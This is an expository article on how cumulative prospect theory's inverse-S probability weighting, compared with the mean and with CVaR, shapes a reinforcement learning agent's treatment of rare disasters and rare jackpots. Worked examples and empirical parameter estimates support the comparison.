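# Inverse-S Probability Weighting and Rare Catastrophic Outcomes in Reinforcement Learning

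## How a learning agent scores a spread of outcomes

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. When chance plays a part, the same behaviour can bring different total rewards, so someone has to choose how to turn that spread of totals into one number for the agent to maximize. The usual choice is the average. Another comes from cumulative prospect theory (CPT), a model of how people choose under risk that the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman set out in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992). The best-known part of CPT is an inverse-S-shaped curve that gives small probabilities more weight than they have and large probabilities less. An agent that learns with such a curve will treat both a one-in-a-hundred crash and a one-in-a-hundred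 windfall as likelier than they are, so the curve does not simply make it more cautious.

Suppose a delivery vehicle can reach its customer by three routes. The steady route earns 10 points every time. The crash route earns 11 points on 99 trips in 100 and loses 89 on the remaining one. The jackpot route earns 9 points on 99 trips in 100 and 109 on the remaining one. All three average 10 points. The crash and jackpot routes also have the same variance, 99, because their outcomes are mirror images around 10. An objective that uses only the average and a penalty on variance therefore scores these two routes equally. Whoever writes an objective that separates them has to decide how many ordinary points to give up to avoid a small chance of the crash, and whether to give up any for a small chance of the jackpot.

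### Policies, episodes and returns

An agent's policy gives the probability of each available action in every situation the agent can be in. An episode is one run from a starting situation to the end of the task, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it. If the agent follows the same policy for thousands of episodes, the returns form a return distribution, which shows how often each total occurs. Training changes the policy, which changes this distribution. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy whose return distribution has the highest mean.

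The mean is the sum of each return multiplied by its true probability. On the crash route, the crash contributes 0.01 × (−89) = −0.89, and the ordinary trips contribute 0.99 × 11 = 10.89. A crash ten times worse and ten times rarer would contribute the same −0.89. If the ordinary return on this route rose from 11 to 11.02, a mean-maximizing agent that had learned the returns and probabilities correctly would take it on every trip.

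Such an agent can still be careful about disasters. In many tasks a disaster ends the episode and the agent loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards, so the return already includes a large part of the loss. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, studied agents with linear rewards and no probability weighting, in problems with a failure state that the agent can never leave. Their optimal behaviour still resembled that of the people prospect theory describes. The value of a position was convex near the failure state and concave far from it, and it changed more with losses than with equal gains. Avoiding catastrophic states therefore isn't enough to show that an agent distorts probabilities.

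### The CPT value

CPT splits returns at a reference point, x₀. Returns above it are gains, returns below it are losses, and what counts is the distance from x₀. With the median estimates from Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, the utility of a gain and the disutility of a loss are

$$u^+(x) = (x-x_0)^{0.88} \;\text{ for } x \ge x_0, \qquad u^-(x) = 2.25\,(x_0-x)^{0.88} \;\text{ for } x \le x_0,$$

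and each is zero on the other side of the reference point. The exponent 0.88 makes each further point matter a little less than the one before. The multiplier 2.25, written λ, is loss aversion: a loss counts 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size.

Then come the probabilities. The Tversky-Kahneman weighting function for gains is

$$w^+(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.61,$$

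and the function for losses, w⁻, has the same form with δ = 0.69 in place of γ. If the parameter were 1, the formula would return p unchanged. Below 1, at the values estimated here, it produces the inverse-S curve, and a lower number bends the curve more.

To see how the pieces combine, it helps to know a fact about ordinary means. For a quantity that is never negative, draw the probability that it exceeds z, for every level z; the area under that line is the mean. CPT bends the height of the line with w before taking the area. It does this once for gains and once for losses, and subtracts:

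$$\mathbb{C}(X) = \int_0^{\infty} w^+\big(P(u^+(X)>z)\big)\,dz \;-\; \int_0^{\infty} w^-\big(P(u^-(X)>z)\big)\,dz.$$

Here X is the return, and the result is its CPT value. Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the expected return is the special case with unchanged probabilities, plain linear utility, no loss aversion and a reference point of zero.

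When the return can take only a few values, the integrals become sums and each value has its own weight. Suppose a trip ends with smashed cargo (−100, probability 0.05), a late delivery (−10, probability 0.15) or an on-time delivery (+20, probability 0.80), and the reference point is zero. For losses, we accumulate probability from the worst outcome upward. The chance of something at least as bad as smashed cargo is 0.05, so that outcome gets a weight of w⁻(0.05) = 0.111. The chance of something at least as bad as a late delivery is 0.20, so late delivery gets w⁻(0.20) − w⁻(0.05) = 0.257 − 0.111 = 0.146. For gains, we accumulate from the best outcome downward. On-time delivery is the only gain here, so its weight is w⁺(0.80).

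| Trip | Return | True probability | Decision weight | Utility | Weight × utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smashed cargo | −100 | 0.05 | 0.111 | −129.5 | −14.4 |
| Late | −10 | 0.15 | 0.257 − 0.111 = 0.146 | −17.1 | −2.5 |
| On time | +20 | 0.80 | 0.607 | +14.0 | +8.5 |

The CPT value is −8.4, although the mean return is +9.5. Loss aversion explains much of the difference, but the same utilities with the true probabilities still give +2.1. The decision weights push the score below zero, mainly by more than doubling the weight of the smashed cargo and, to a smaller extent, by reducing the weight of the likely success. An outcome gains extra weight when it is both improbable and at the end of the ranking. Lateness is also a fairly improbable loss, but it keeps almost exactly its true weight because it is not at the end.

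The three weights add up to 0.86. Tversky and Kahneman note that the sum can be less or more than 1 when a gamble mixes gains and losses, because gains and losses have separate weighting curves. When the outcomes are all gains or all losses, the weights always add up to 1.

The original 1979 version of prospect theory reweighted each outcome's probability separately, which goes badly wrong when there are many possible outcomes, as there usually are with returns. *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Prashanth, Jie and colleagues, 2015) uses an example from Fennema and Wakker with twenty outcomes from −10 to 180, each with probability 0.05. If the outcomes are ten apart and the 1992 curves are applied to each one separately, the twenty weights add up to about 2.6. With linear utility, the gamble then scores about 224, more than a guaranteed payment of 180, its best possible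 outcome. Cumulative weights avoid this problem. The top outcome still gets a weight of 0.132, but the outcome 100 gets w⁺(0.45) − w⁺(0.40), or about 0.025, which is half its true probability.

### The fourfold pattern

The curve comes from an experiment with 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. A computer showed each student a gamble, such as a 5% chance to win 100 dollars, beside a list of sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second, finer list then narrowed down the sum at which the student switched, called the gamble's cash equivalent. A person is risk seeking if they value a gamble above its average payoff and risk averse if they value it below.

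| Gamble | Average | Median cash equivalent | Risk-seeking choices for gambles of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance to win 100 dollars | 5 | 14 | 78% |
| 95% chance to win 100 dollars | 95 | 78 | 10% |
| 5% chance to lose 100 dollars | −5 | −8 | 20% |
| 95% chance to lose 100 dollars | −95 | −84 | 87% |

The last column pools all gambles with probabilities of at most 0.1, or of at least 0.5. People overpaid for unlikely gains and paid extra to avoid unlikely losses. They accepted a sure amount below the average payoff in place of a likely gain, and they gambled on a likely loss rather than accept a sure loss close to it. When the outcome was rare, then, people sought risk for gains and avoided it for losses. Tversky and Kahneman write that overweighting small probabilities "contributes to the popularity of both lotteries and insurance."

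The pattern is fairly well established in people. It held in full for 22 of the 25 students. The other three all departed from it in the same case, taking the gamble more often than not when faced with a small chance of a loss. The students earned a flat fee, so their answers did not affect their pay, but real stakes do not seem to eliminate the overweighting. Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment in which Kachelmeier and Shehata let students in Beijing earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Those students still priced a 5% chance of winning at about three times its average value. However, their bets offered only a prize or nothing, so the results are little evidence of how people treat a real chance of ruin.

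The theory also has limits that matter more for disasters than for laboratory choices. Tversky and Kahneman claim a good fit for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. Below that range, they say, people may greatly overweight a small probability or neglect it altogether, and they expect their pattern for small probabilities to hold only when the outcomes are not extreme. A crash with a probability of one in a million is both too unlikely and too extreme to fall within what they measured. They also offer the theory as a description of how people choose, not as advice on how to choose.

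### Conditional value-at-risk

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is a simpler way to make an agent attend to bad outcomes. CVaR at level α is the average return over the worst α share of outcomes:

$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(X) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} q_{\beta}(X)\,d\beta,$$

where q_β is the β quantile, the return that marks off the lowest β share of the distribution. For level 0.05, line up 100 typical trips from worst to best and average the first five. On the crash route these are one crash at −89 and four ordinary trips at 11, which gives −45 / 5 = −9. On the steady route the answer is 10. On the jackpot route it is 9, and it would still be 9 if the jackpot were a million.

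Papers define CVaR in different ways. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) uses the same convention as here, the expected return over a lower tail of a given mass. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) uses losses and measures the level from the opposite end, so its level 0.95 is level 0.05 here. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines CVaR as the mean of all returns at or below the α quantile. This gives the same result when returns are continuously distributed, but the result can differ when many trips have exactly the same return. On the crash route, the 5% quantile is 11 and every trip returns 11 or less, so this definition averages all the trips and gives the overall mean of 10, which hides the crash. The integral avoids this by including only enough ordinary trips to fill the 5%.

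CVaR also reweights probabilities. The CPT formula yields CVaR if w⁻(p) rises linearly from 0 to 1 as p goes from 0 to α and stays at 1 afterwards, w⁺(p) = 1 − w⁻(1 − p), and the returns are not transformed. Lepel and Barakat list this as a special case of CPT. With α = 0.05, the crash gets weight 0.2 and the ordinary trips 0.8, so the score is 0.2 × (−89) + 0.8 × 11, which again gives −9. CVaR is a distortion risk measure, which means it reweights cumulative probabilities with a single function and does not transform outcomes. CPT uses a separate weighting function on each side of the reference point and also applies a utility function to outcomes.

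The three routes now come apart. For the CPT column the reference point is 10, the return of the steady route.

| Route | Mean | CVaR at level 0.05 | CPT value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: always 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Crash: 11, or −89 with probability 0.01 | 10 | −9 | −4.2 |
| Jackpot: 9, or 109 with probability 0.01 | 10 | 9 | +1.0 |

The scores are on different scales, so only their order within a column is meaningful. An agent that maximizes the mean has no reason to prefer any route. The CVaR agent takes the steady route. The CPT agent also avoids the crash route, but it takes the jackpot route.

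### CPT as a training objective, and two expectations about it

Prashanth and colleagues believed they were the first to combine CPT with reinforcement learning, though they credit Lin with a 2013 CPT measure for abstract decision problems with a known model. They were mainly interested in systems that serve people, rather than in disasters. If people judge outcomes as CPT describes, a system that maximizes the CPT value should suit them better than one that maximizes an average. In their running example of traffic lights, drivers compare their delay with what they are used to and count a longer delay as a loss.

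Lepel and Barakat list only a handful of later studies. One of these, by Ethayarajh and colleagues in 2024, brought prospect theory into the fine-tuning of large language models but left out the probability weighting. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) instead uses CPT to model the person whose choices teach a robot its reward function. If someone rejects a risky manoeuvre, the robot should work out whether the person dislikes the outcome or overweights its probability. This approach corrects for the weighting curve when interpreting human choices, instead of building the curve into the agent's objective.

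Some researchers expect the curve to make an agent safer. An agent seldom knows the true probability of a rare event, and Prashanth and colleagues argue that CPT "inflates low probabilities and thus can account for modeling errors". If the designers have underestimated the chance of a disaster, the extra weight partly corrects their error. Lepel and Barakat expect a similar benefit in a thought experiment about an agent that helps a physician treat chronic pain. As the risk of dependency grows, they write, the policy would move away from opioids because it overweights rare catastrophic outcomes. They do not test this with a trained agent, and they acknowledge that some patients underweight such risks.

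The rival expectation, that the curve makes an agent gamble, draws on the same two papers. Prashanth and colleagues illustrate their argument about modelling errors with a rare gain. One stock pays 10,000 dollars with probability 0.001 and otherwise nothing, while another pays a certain 11 dollars. The second stock has the higher mean, but the first would if its true probability of paying were 0.002. With the 1992 estimates, CPT already ranks the first stock higher at 0.001. This protects an agent that has underestimated the chance of the gain, but if its estimate was right or too high, it has chosen the stock with the lower mean. Lepel and Barakat built a small grid world in which one cell pays a million points with probability 0.01 and otherwise loses the agent a thousand. Their CPT agent went for that cell more readily than an agent with an exponential utility and no probability weighting,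 which they attribute partly to the inflated weight on small probabilities.

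## How much extra weight a rare outcome receives

With the 1992 estimates, a crash with a true probability of 1% gets a weight of 4%. Whether an agent would also overweight a one-in-a-million crash, and by how much, depends on the weighting curve very close to zero. The overweighting factor, w(p)/p, is the ratio of an extreme outcome's weight to its true probability. It applies directly to the worst loss and the best gain, because their decision weights are w⁻(p) and w⁺(p).

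### The factor near zero

The Tversky-Kahneman curve for losses divides p^δ by (p^δ + (1−p)^δ)^(1/δ). As p shrinks, p^δ goes to 0 and (1−p)^δ goes to 1, so the divisor approaches 1. That leaves

$$w^-(p) \approx p^{\delta}, \qquad \frac{w^-(p)}{p} \approx p^{\delta-1} = p^{-0.31}.$$

For gains, the same steps give p^(γ−1), or p^(−0.39). Both exponents are negative, so the factor grows without limit as the outcome becomes rarer. Each tenfold fall in probability multiplies the factor by about 2.0 for losses and 2.5 for gains. The approximation is 5 to 9% too high at a probability of 1 in 100, and less than 1% too high at 1 in 10,000.

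By contrast, CVaR at level α multiplies the weight of the worst outcome by 1/α if its probability p is smaller than α, because the outcome then fills a share p/α of the tail. At level 0.05 the factor is 20, whether the disaster happens once in a hundred episodes or once in a million.

| True probability | Losses, Tversky-Kahneman | Gains, Tversky-Kahneman | Prelec, exponent 0.65 | Losses, CVaR at level 0.05 |
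|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.4 | 14 | 30 | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17 | 36 | 145 | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 72 | 219 | 4,040 | 20 |

For losses, CVaR at this level exaggerates the probability of a rare outcome more than the Tversky-Kahneman curve does, until that probability falls below about 1 in 16,000 and the curve exaggerates it more.

The weight of a rare loss still goes to zero as p does, even though the factor by which it exceeds p grows. A one-in-a-million loss has a weight of only 0.007%. A disaster's contribution also depends on how bad it is. Suppose one disaster is ten times worse than another and ten times rarer. The two contribute equally to the mean, and equally to CVaR as long as both fit inside the tail. Under CPT, the rarer one has a weight smaller by a factor of 10^0.69 but a disutility larger by a factor of 10^0.88, so it contributes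 about 55% more. The flattening of utility only partly offsets the weighting. With these estimates, a loss with a fixed mean counts for more under CPT as it is concentrated into rarer and larger disasters.

The curve also has an infinite slope at zero. Consider two safety measures that each cut the probability of a crash by one in a million. One removes a one-in-a-million risk entirely, and the other brings a 1% risk down to 0.9999%. A mean-maximizing agent values the two equally, as does a CVaR agent, which counts each reduction 20 times. A CPT agent counts the complete removal 72 times and the other reduction about 2.6 times. People seem to share this attitude to some extent. Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 illustration was a forced game of Russian roulette, in which a player would pay much more to go from one bullet to none than from four bullets to three. The slope also has a practical drawback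 for a learning agent. The policy gradient that Lepel and Barakat derive contains the derivative of w, so the rarest returns get the largest multipliers.

### A second curve that fits about as well

Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, proposed a different formula with the same inverse-S shape:

$$w(p) = \exp\!\big(-(-\ln p)^{0.65}\big).$$

Prelec used an exponent of 0.65 when he plotted his function against published estimates, and he found the curves "remarkably close". At a probability of 5%, his function gives a weight of 0.130, while the two Tversky-Kahneman curves give 0.132 for gains and 0.111 for losses. It would take a lot of data to tell the three curves apart.

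Prelec's function and the Tversky-Kahneman curve for losses diverge sharply near zero. Prelec's function gives a one-in-a-million event a weight of about 0.4%, which is 56 times its weight under the Tversky-Kahneman curve. As p approaches zero, the Tversky-Kahneman weight shrinks like a fixed power of p, while Prelec's shrinks more slowly than any positive power of p. An agent using Prelec's function is therefore less sensitive to differences between tiny risks. If a risk doubles from one in a million to two in a million, its weight rises by 20% under Prelec's function, 61% under the Tversky-Kahneman curve, and 100% under the mean or CVaR.

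Prelec wanted this property. His intuition was that someone who would take a sure 100,000 dollars over a coin toss for 300,000 might still prefer a one-in-a-million ticket for 300,000 to a two-in-a-million ticket for 100,000. He then derived the formula from assumptions about preferences, mainly one he calls compound invariance. Suppose a person is indifferent between 10,000 dollars for sure and a coin toss for 30,000, and also between a coin toss for 10,000 and a die roll for 30,000. Compound invariance requires the same pattern to hold, once the dollar amounts have been adjusted, if the person must win each coin toss or die roll twice in a row, or any number of times in a row. Long runs of wins are very unlikely, so this assumption extrapolates the curve from ordinary probabilities to tiny ones. Prelec supports the behaviour near zero with intuitions about small chances rather than measurements.

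### A choice with only a disaster in it

The effect on behaviour is easiest to see in a gamble without a jackpot. An agent can decline and receive nothing, or accept and either gain c with probability 1 − p or lose L with probability p. The reference point is zero. Under each rule, the agent accepts as long as the ratio L/c does not exceed some maximum.

Take p = 0.001. For the mean, the agent is indifferent when 0.999c = 0.001L, so it refuses once L is more than 999 times c. For CVaR at level 0.05, the disaster fills 2% of the tail and the ordinary gain fills the other 98%, so the limit is 0.98/0.02 = 49. For CPT, the agent is indifferent when

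$$w^+(0.999)\,c^{0.88} = 2.25\,w^-(0.001)\,L^{0.88}.$$

The weights are 0.977 and 0.0084. L^0.88 can therefore be at most 51.6 times c^0.88, and raising both sides to the power 1/0.88 shows that L/c can be at most 88.

| Probability of the disaster | Mean | CPT, Tversky-Kahneman curves | CPT, Prelec's curve | CVaR at level 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 14 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 88 | 21 | 49 |
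| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 543 | 49 | 499 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 20,100 | 209 | 49,999 |

*Largest loss the agent will risk, as a multiple of the gain. A lower number means more caution.*

Both CPT and CVaR are far more cautious than the mean at every probability in the table. With the Tversky-Kahneman curves, the CVaR agent is more cautious than the CPT agent when the disaster's probability is above about 1 in 15,000, and less cautious below that. The gap is wide when the disaster is relatively common. Once its probability reaches 5%, the disaster fills the whole tail that CVaR averages over, and the CVaR agent refuses to risk any loss, however large the gain.

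The crossing point depends heavily on the CVaR level. At level 0.01, an outcome in the tail counts 100 times its probability, and the CPT agent becomes the more cautious one only when the disaster is rarer than about 1 in 26 million. CPT protects better than CVaR at any fixed level once a disaster is rare enough, but such a disaster may be rarer than any the designers care about.

For very rare and very large disasters, all of the extra caution in the CPT column comes from the probability weights, not from loss aversion. If the agent keeps the CPT utility but uses the true probabilities, its limit at 1 in 1,000 is about 1,020, almost the same as for the mean. At one in a million, its limit is 2.6 million, which makes it considerably less cautious than an agent that maximizes the mean. Loss aversion multiplies every loss by the same 2.25, while the exponent 0.88 shrinks an enormous loss by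 much more than it shrinks a small gain, so the probability weights also have to offset this shrinkage.

This makes the result depend heavily on the shape of the curve near zero. When the probability of the loss is one in a million, the Tversky-Kahneman agent will risk losing up to 20,100 times the gain, and the Prelec agent only up to 209 times, although both curves describe people's choices reasonably well at ordinary probabilities.

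### Where the measurements stop

The smallest probability in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment was 1%. It appeared in only four of the gambles they report, with stakes of $200 and $400. Their model fits even these gambles rather loosely.

| Gamble | Average | Median cash equivalent | Cash equivalent from the fitted curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance to win 200 dollars | 2 | 10 | 7.4 |
| 1% chance to win 400 dollars | 4 | 12 | 14.9 |
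| 1% chance to lose 200 dollars | −2 | −3 | −5.1 |
| 1% chance to lose 400 dollars | −4 | −14 | −10.2 |

The students overpaid in all four cases, as the theory predicts, but by varying amounts. They valued the smaller loss at 1.5 times its expected value and the larger one at 3.5 times. Data from 25 people choosing among a few dozen gambles are too limited to estimate very precisely how much extra weight a 1% chance receives.

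This experiment has no data below 1%. The factor of 72 for a one-in-a-million loss comes from extrapolating a formula with one fitted parameter down four more powers of ten. Tversky and Kahneman claimed a good fit only between 5% and 95%. The growth rate p^(−0.31) depends on the choice of formula. Prelec's function, fitted to much the same evidence, has a different growth rate, and the data from the tested range do not show which is right.

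### People who ignore small risks

Research on insurance gives some idea of how people treat rarer losses, since buying insurance means paying a small, certain amount to avoid a large, uncertain loss. Using a model with a weighting curve but no reference point, Jaspersen, Peter and Ragin (2022), in *Probability weighting and insurance demand in a unified framework*, show that the overweighting factor, w(p)/p, is the highest price, as a multiple of the average loss, at which a person still buys full cover. Without probability weighting, a risk-averse person stops buying full cover once the price exceeds the average loss. If the Tversky-Kahneman curve for losses also held for very rare losses, people would fully insure against a one-in-a-million loss at prices up to 72 times the average loss.

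Probability weighting can explain why people tend to overinsure modest risks, for instance by paying too much for a low deductible. Jaspersen and colleagues illustrate this with a study of car and home insurance by Barseghyan and others, in which the average probabilities of a claim were 2.1%, 6.9% and 8.4%, close to the range that Tversky and Kahneman tested.

The prediction fails for rare and severe losses. In *Insurance and Probability Weighting Functions*, al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2009) showed that the standard curves would lead people to insure fully against any loss of sufficiently low probability, even with fixed costs and an unfair price, which people don't do. In experiments that Kunreuther and colleagues published in 1978, subjects could insure against losses of varying size and probability, with the average loss held constant. The share who bought insurance dropped sharply below a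 certain probability, whether the price was fair, too high, or subsidized. An agent with the 1992 estimates would instead become more willing to insure as the loss became rarer, because it gives more weight to a given average loss when it is concentrated into a rarer disaster. Jaspersen and colleagues similarly conclude that probability weighting helps to explain why people buy too much insurance, but not why they buy too little.

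al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2010), in *Probability Weighting Functions*, add examples from everyday life. Before the law required seat belts in the United States, only 10 to 20% of motorists wore them. Drivers run red lights to save a minute at most, and talk on the phone at the wheel. The authors read all of this as people ignoring very improbable disasters. These examples are weaker evidence than the experiments, because nobody told the drivers their true probability of a crash. A driver who thinks he is better than average may be underestimating the risk rather than giving a known risk too little weight, and al-Nowaihi and Dhami themselves mention overconfidence about seat belts. In Kunreuther's experiments the subjects knew the probabilities.

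In *Loss Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Shape of the Probability Weighting Function*, Rablen (2023) reviews insurance experiments in which many subjects would pay large sums to avoid a rare loss and many others would pay nothing. One proposed explanation is that some people look first at the probability and dismiss anything below a threshold, while others look first at the size of the loss. If so, there may be no single human weight for a one-in-a-million disaster, and an average over both groups would describe hardly anyone.

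Kahneman and Tversky's original 1979 theory allowed for both reactions. It had an editing phase, in which a person could discard extremely improbable outcomes before weighing the rest, and its weighting curve had gaps at both ends. The 1992 version has no editing phase. According to al-Nowaihi and Dhami, Tversky and Kahneman had to drop it because cumulative weights require a continuous curve.

### A curve that falls back towards zero

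The usual formulas can't represent someone who overweights a 5% risk and neglects a one-in-a-million risk. As Rablen notes, each formula's slope at a probability of zero is either infinite or zero, depending on its parameter. But the parameter values that give a slope of zero also remove the inverse-S shape, so the formulas no longer overweight ordinary small probabilities.

al-Nowaihi and Dhami's solution is a composite weighting function made of three pieces of Prelec's formula. The middle piece has an exponent below 1 and gives the familiar inverse-S shape. Below a chosen probability, a second piece takes over that has an exponent above 1:

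$$w(p) = \exp\!\big(-\beta_0(-\ln p)^{a_0}\big), \qquad a_0 > 1,$$

where β₀ is set so that the pieces meet. A third piece near certainty makes the agent treat almost certain outcomes as nearly certain. The whole curve is continuous and increasing, so it works with cumulative weights, but now w(p)/p goes to zero instead of infinity.

As an illustration, suppose an agent uses Prelec's exponent of 0.65 for probabilities down to 1 in 1,000 and an exponent of 2 below that, which makes β₀ about 0.074. The overweighting factor is 30 at 1 in 1,000 and 19 at 1 in 10,000. It drops below 1 shortly before 1 in a million, where it is 0.8. At 1 in 100 million it is about 0.001, so the agent practically ignores the disaster.

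With the same CPT utility as before, this agent would accept a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of a loss as large as 3.4 million times the possible gain. The limit was 999,999 times for the mean, 20,100 for the Tversky-Kahneman curves and 209 for Prelec's. The three CPT agents have the same utility function and give broadly similar weights to a 5% probability, yet the highest of their limits is more than 16,000 times the lowest.

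Psychologists want the curve that describes people best, and the composite function has a good claim to be that curve for the insurance experiments. Someone training an agent may instead want overweighting to protect it when its designers have underestimated a risk. This requires a weighting factor well above 1 at the probability in question, so a curve that copied people who skip flood insurance would remove the protection for the rarest disasters. Designers who want it have to choose the curve's shape below 1% themselves, because the 1992 experiment doesn't supply that shape.

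## Choices that contain both a rare disaster and a rare jackpot

When an agent weighs a small, likely gain against a rare disaster, the inverse-S curve makes it careful. If the gamble is turned around, the same curve makes it reckless. Suppose an agent can take a ticket that loses 1 point with probability 0.99 and wins X with probability 0.01. With a reference point of zero, a CPT agent accepts when

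$$w^+(0.01)\,X^{0.88} > 2.25\,w^-(0.99).$$

The agent gives the jackpot a weight of 0.055 and the loss a weight of 0.945, so it accepts any jackpot above about 63. At 63 the ticket loses 0.36 points on average, and a mean-maximizing agent would require a jackpot of at least 99. The weighting curve alone makes the agent accept these losing tickets. An agent with the same utility function and the true probabilities would require at least 466, because loss aversion more than doubles the importance of the lost point.

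The CPT agent accepts worse tickets as the jackpot gets rarer. It accepts a jackpot of 306 at a probability of 1 in 1,000, and one of 36,000 at a probability of 1 in a million. An even bet at 1 in a million would pay 999,999, so the agent loses 96% of its stake on average. CVaR at level 0.05 refuses all of these tickets, however large the jackpot, because the worst 5% of outcomes are all losses of 1.

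### Equal stakes in both tails

Now put a disaster and a jackpot of the same size into one gamble. The agent gains X with probability p, loses X with probability p, and otherwise gets nothing. The mean is zero, so a mean-maximizing agent is indifferent. For a CPT agent the middle outcome has no utility, and X^0.88 appears on both sides and cancels. The agent accepts when

$$\frac{w^+(p)}{w^-(p)} > \lambda = 2.25.$$

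| Probability of each tail | Jackpot's weight divided by disaster's weight | CPT agent at equal stakes | Smallest jackpot it accepts, as a multiple of the disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1.18 | refuses | 2.08 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.39 | refuses | 1.72 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.72 | refuses | 1.36 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.08 | refuses | 1.09 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.02 | accepts | 0.72 |

The agent switches from rejecting the gamble to accepting it at a probability of about 1 in 26,000. Near zero, the weights on the jackpot and the disaster behave like p^0.61 and p^0.69, so their ratio is roughly p^(−0.08). This ratio rises by about 20% with each tenfold fall in p, while λ stays constant, so the jackpot's extra weight eventually exceeds loss aversion. At one in a million, the agent accepts even when the jackpot is a quarter smaller than the disaster.

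The CVaR agent refuses at every p. The average of the worst 5% of outcomes can't be higher than the average of all outcomes, which is zero here, and any loss in that 5% makes its average negative.

### How firm the threshold is

If the ratio of weights is about p^(γ−δ), the threshold is about λ^(−1/(δ−γ)). With the 1992 curvatures, this is λ^(−12.5), so modest differences in λ produce very large differences in the threshold.

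Estimates of λ vary considerably. Tversky and Kahneman reported a median of 2.25 but gave no measure of spread. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and put the mean at 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. An earlier version, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (2021), gives the median estimate as 1.69. It also describes a smaller analysis by Walasek and others, who refitted one CPT model to the raw data of 17 articles on gambles that mix gains and losses, and got an average of 1.31.

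| λ | Source | Agent accepts equal stakes when each tail is rarer than |
|---|---|---|
| 1.31 | Walasek and others, average | 1 in 54 |
| 1.69 | Brown and colleagues, median | 1 in 830 |
| 1.955 | Brown and colleagues, mean | 1 in 4,700 |
| 2.25 | Tversky and Kahneman | 1 in 26,000 |

Varying λ within its 95% interval is enough to move the threshold from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 11,000. With the lowest λ in the table, the agent already accepts at a probability of 1%. Changing only λ is a slightly unfair test of the theory, though, because nobody measures λ in isolation. Brown and colleagues show that the λ a researcher infers from a mixed gamble is a ratio of utilities multiplied by a ratio of decision weights, so a different pair of curves would have produced a different λ from the same choices.

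The reversal also needs γ to be below δ. If both curves are the same, the ratio is 1 at every p, and any λ above 1 makes the agent refuse equal stakes however rare they are. The 1992 gap is only 0.08. *A parametric analysis of prospect theory's functionals for the general population* (Booij, van Praag and van de Kuilen, 2010) collects later estimates, and the gap varies among them. Abdellaoui's estimates from 2000 are 0.60 and 0.70, which with λ at 2.25 would raise the threshold to about 1 in 3,600. Two other studies each report the same value for both curves, 0.76 in one and 0.91 in the other, which removes the reversal. At least one of them is weak evidence, because Harrison and Rutström assumed that the curves were the same before they fitted them. A 2005 study by Tu found a distorted curve for losses and no distortion for gains, so an agent built on those estimates would be cautious about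 rare disasters without gambling on rare jackpots.

Booij and colleagues also averaged estimates for a more flexible curve, in which one number sets the bend and another sets the height. The bend is still slightly stronger for gains (0.69, against 0.72 for losses, where lower means more bend), so there is still a threshold probability below which the agent accepts the gamble. But the curve is higher for losses, and with the average λ of 2.07 and a stake of 1, that threshold is about 2 in 10 quadrillion, which is too small to matter to a designer. The equal-stakes reversal does follow from the 1992 estimates, but it depends heavily on which parameter estimates are used.

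The size of the stakes canceled out above only because Tversky and Kahneman estimated the same utility exponent, 0.88, for gains and losses. When the exponents differ, the weight ratio has to exceed λ multiplied by X raised to the loss exponent minus the gain exponent. Booij and colleagues report average exponents of 0.69 for gains and 0.86 for losses. With these values, a stake of 1,000 raises the threshold from 2.07 to 6.7, so larger stakes make the agent more cautious. The unequal exponents also make the agent sensitive to units. Multiplying every reward by 100 doesn't change a mean-maximizing agent's choices, but here it has about the same effect as doubling λ.

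### A jackpot rarer than the disaster

Equal probabilities are a special case, and the CPT agent can choose worse when the jackpot is much rarer than the disaster. Suppose an option has a 1% chance of losing 100 points and a one-in-a-million chance of a jackpot. The expected loss from the disaster is 1 point, so a mean-maximizing agent requires a jackpot of at least 1 million points. With the 1992 estimates, the CPT agent accepts a jackpot of about 93,000, which has an expected value of about 0.093 points, less than a tenth of the expected loss.

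Making the curves equal doesn't fix this, because the agent still accepts a jackpot of 325,000 when both have the loss curvature of 0.69. The cause is the combination of the utility exponent and γ. When a jackpot becomes ten times rarer and ten times larger, its utility rises by a factor of 10^0.88 and its weight falls by a factor of about 10^0.61, so it counts for 86% more although its contribution to the mean hasn't changed. The same change makes a disaster count for only 55% more.

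### The St. Petersburg game

The St. Petersburg game, which Daniel Bernoulli analysed in 1738, is an extreme case of this. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives 2ⁿ ducats if the first heads comes on toss n. The probability of that is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible length adds 1 to the mean, and the mean is infinite. Yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. Bernoulli's solution was that extra money matters less to someone who already has a lot. This also works with the CPT utility function, as long as it is applied to the true probabilities. With an exponent of 0.88, the game is worth about 16 ducats.

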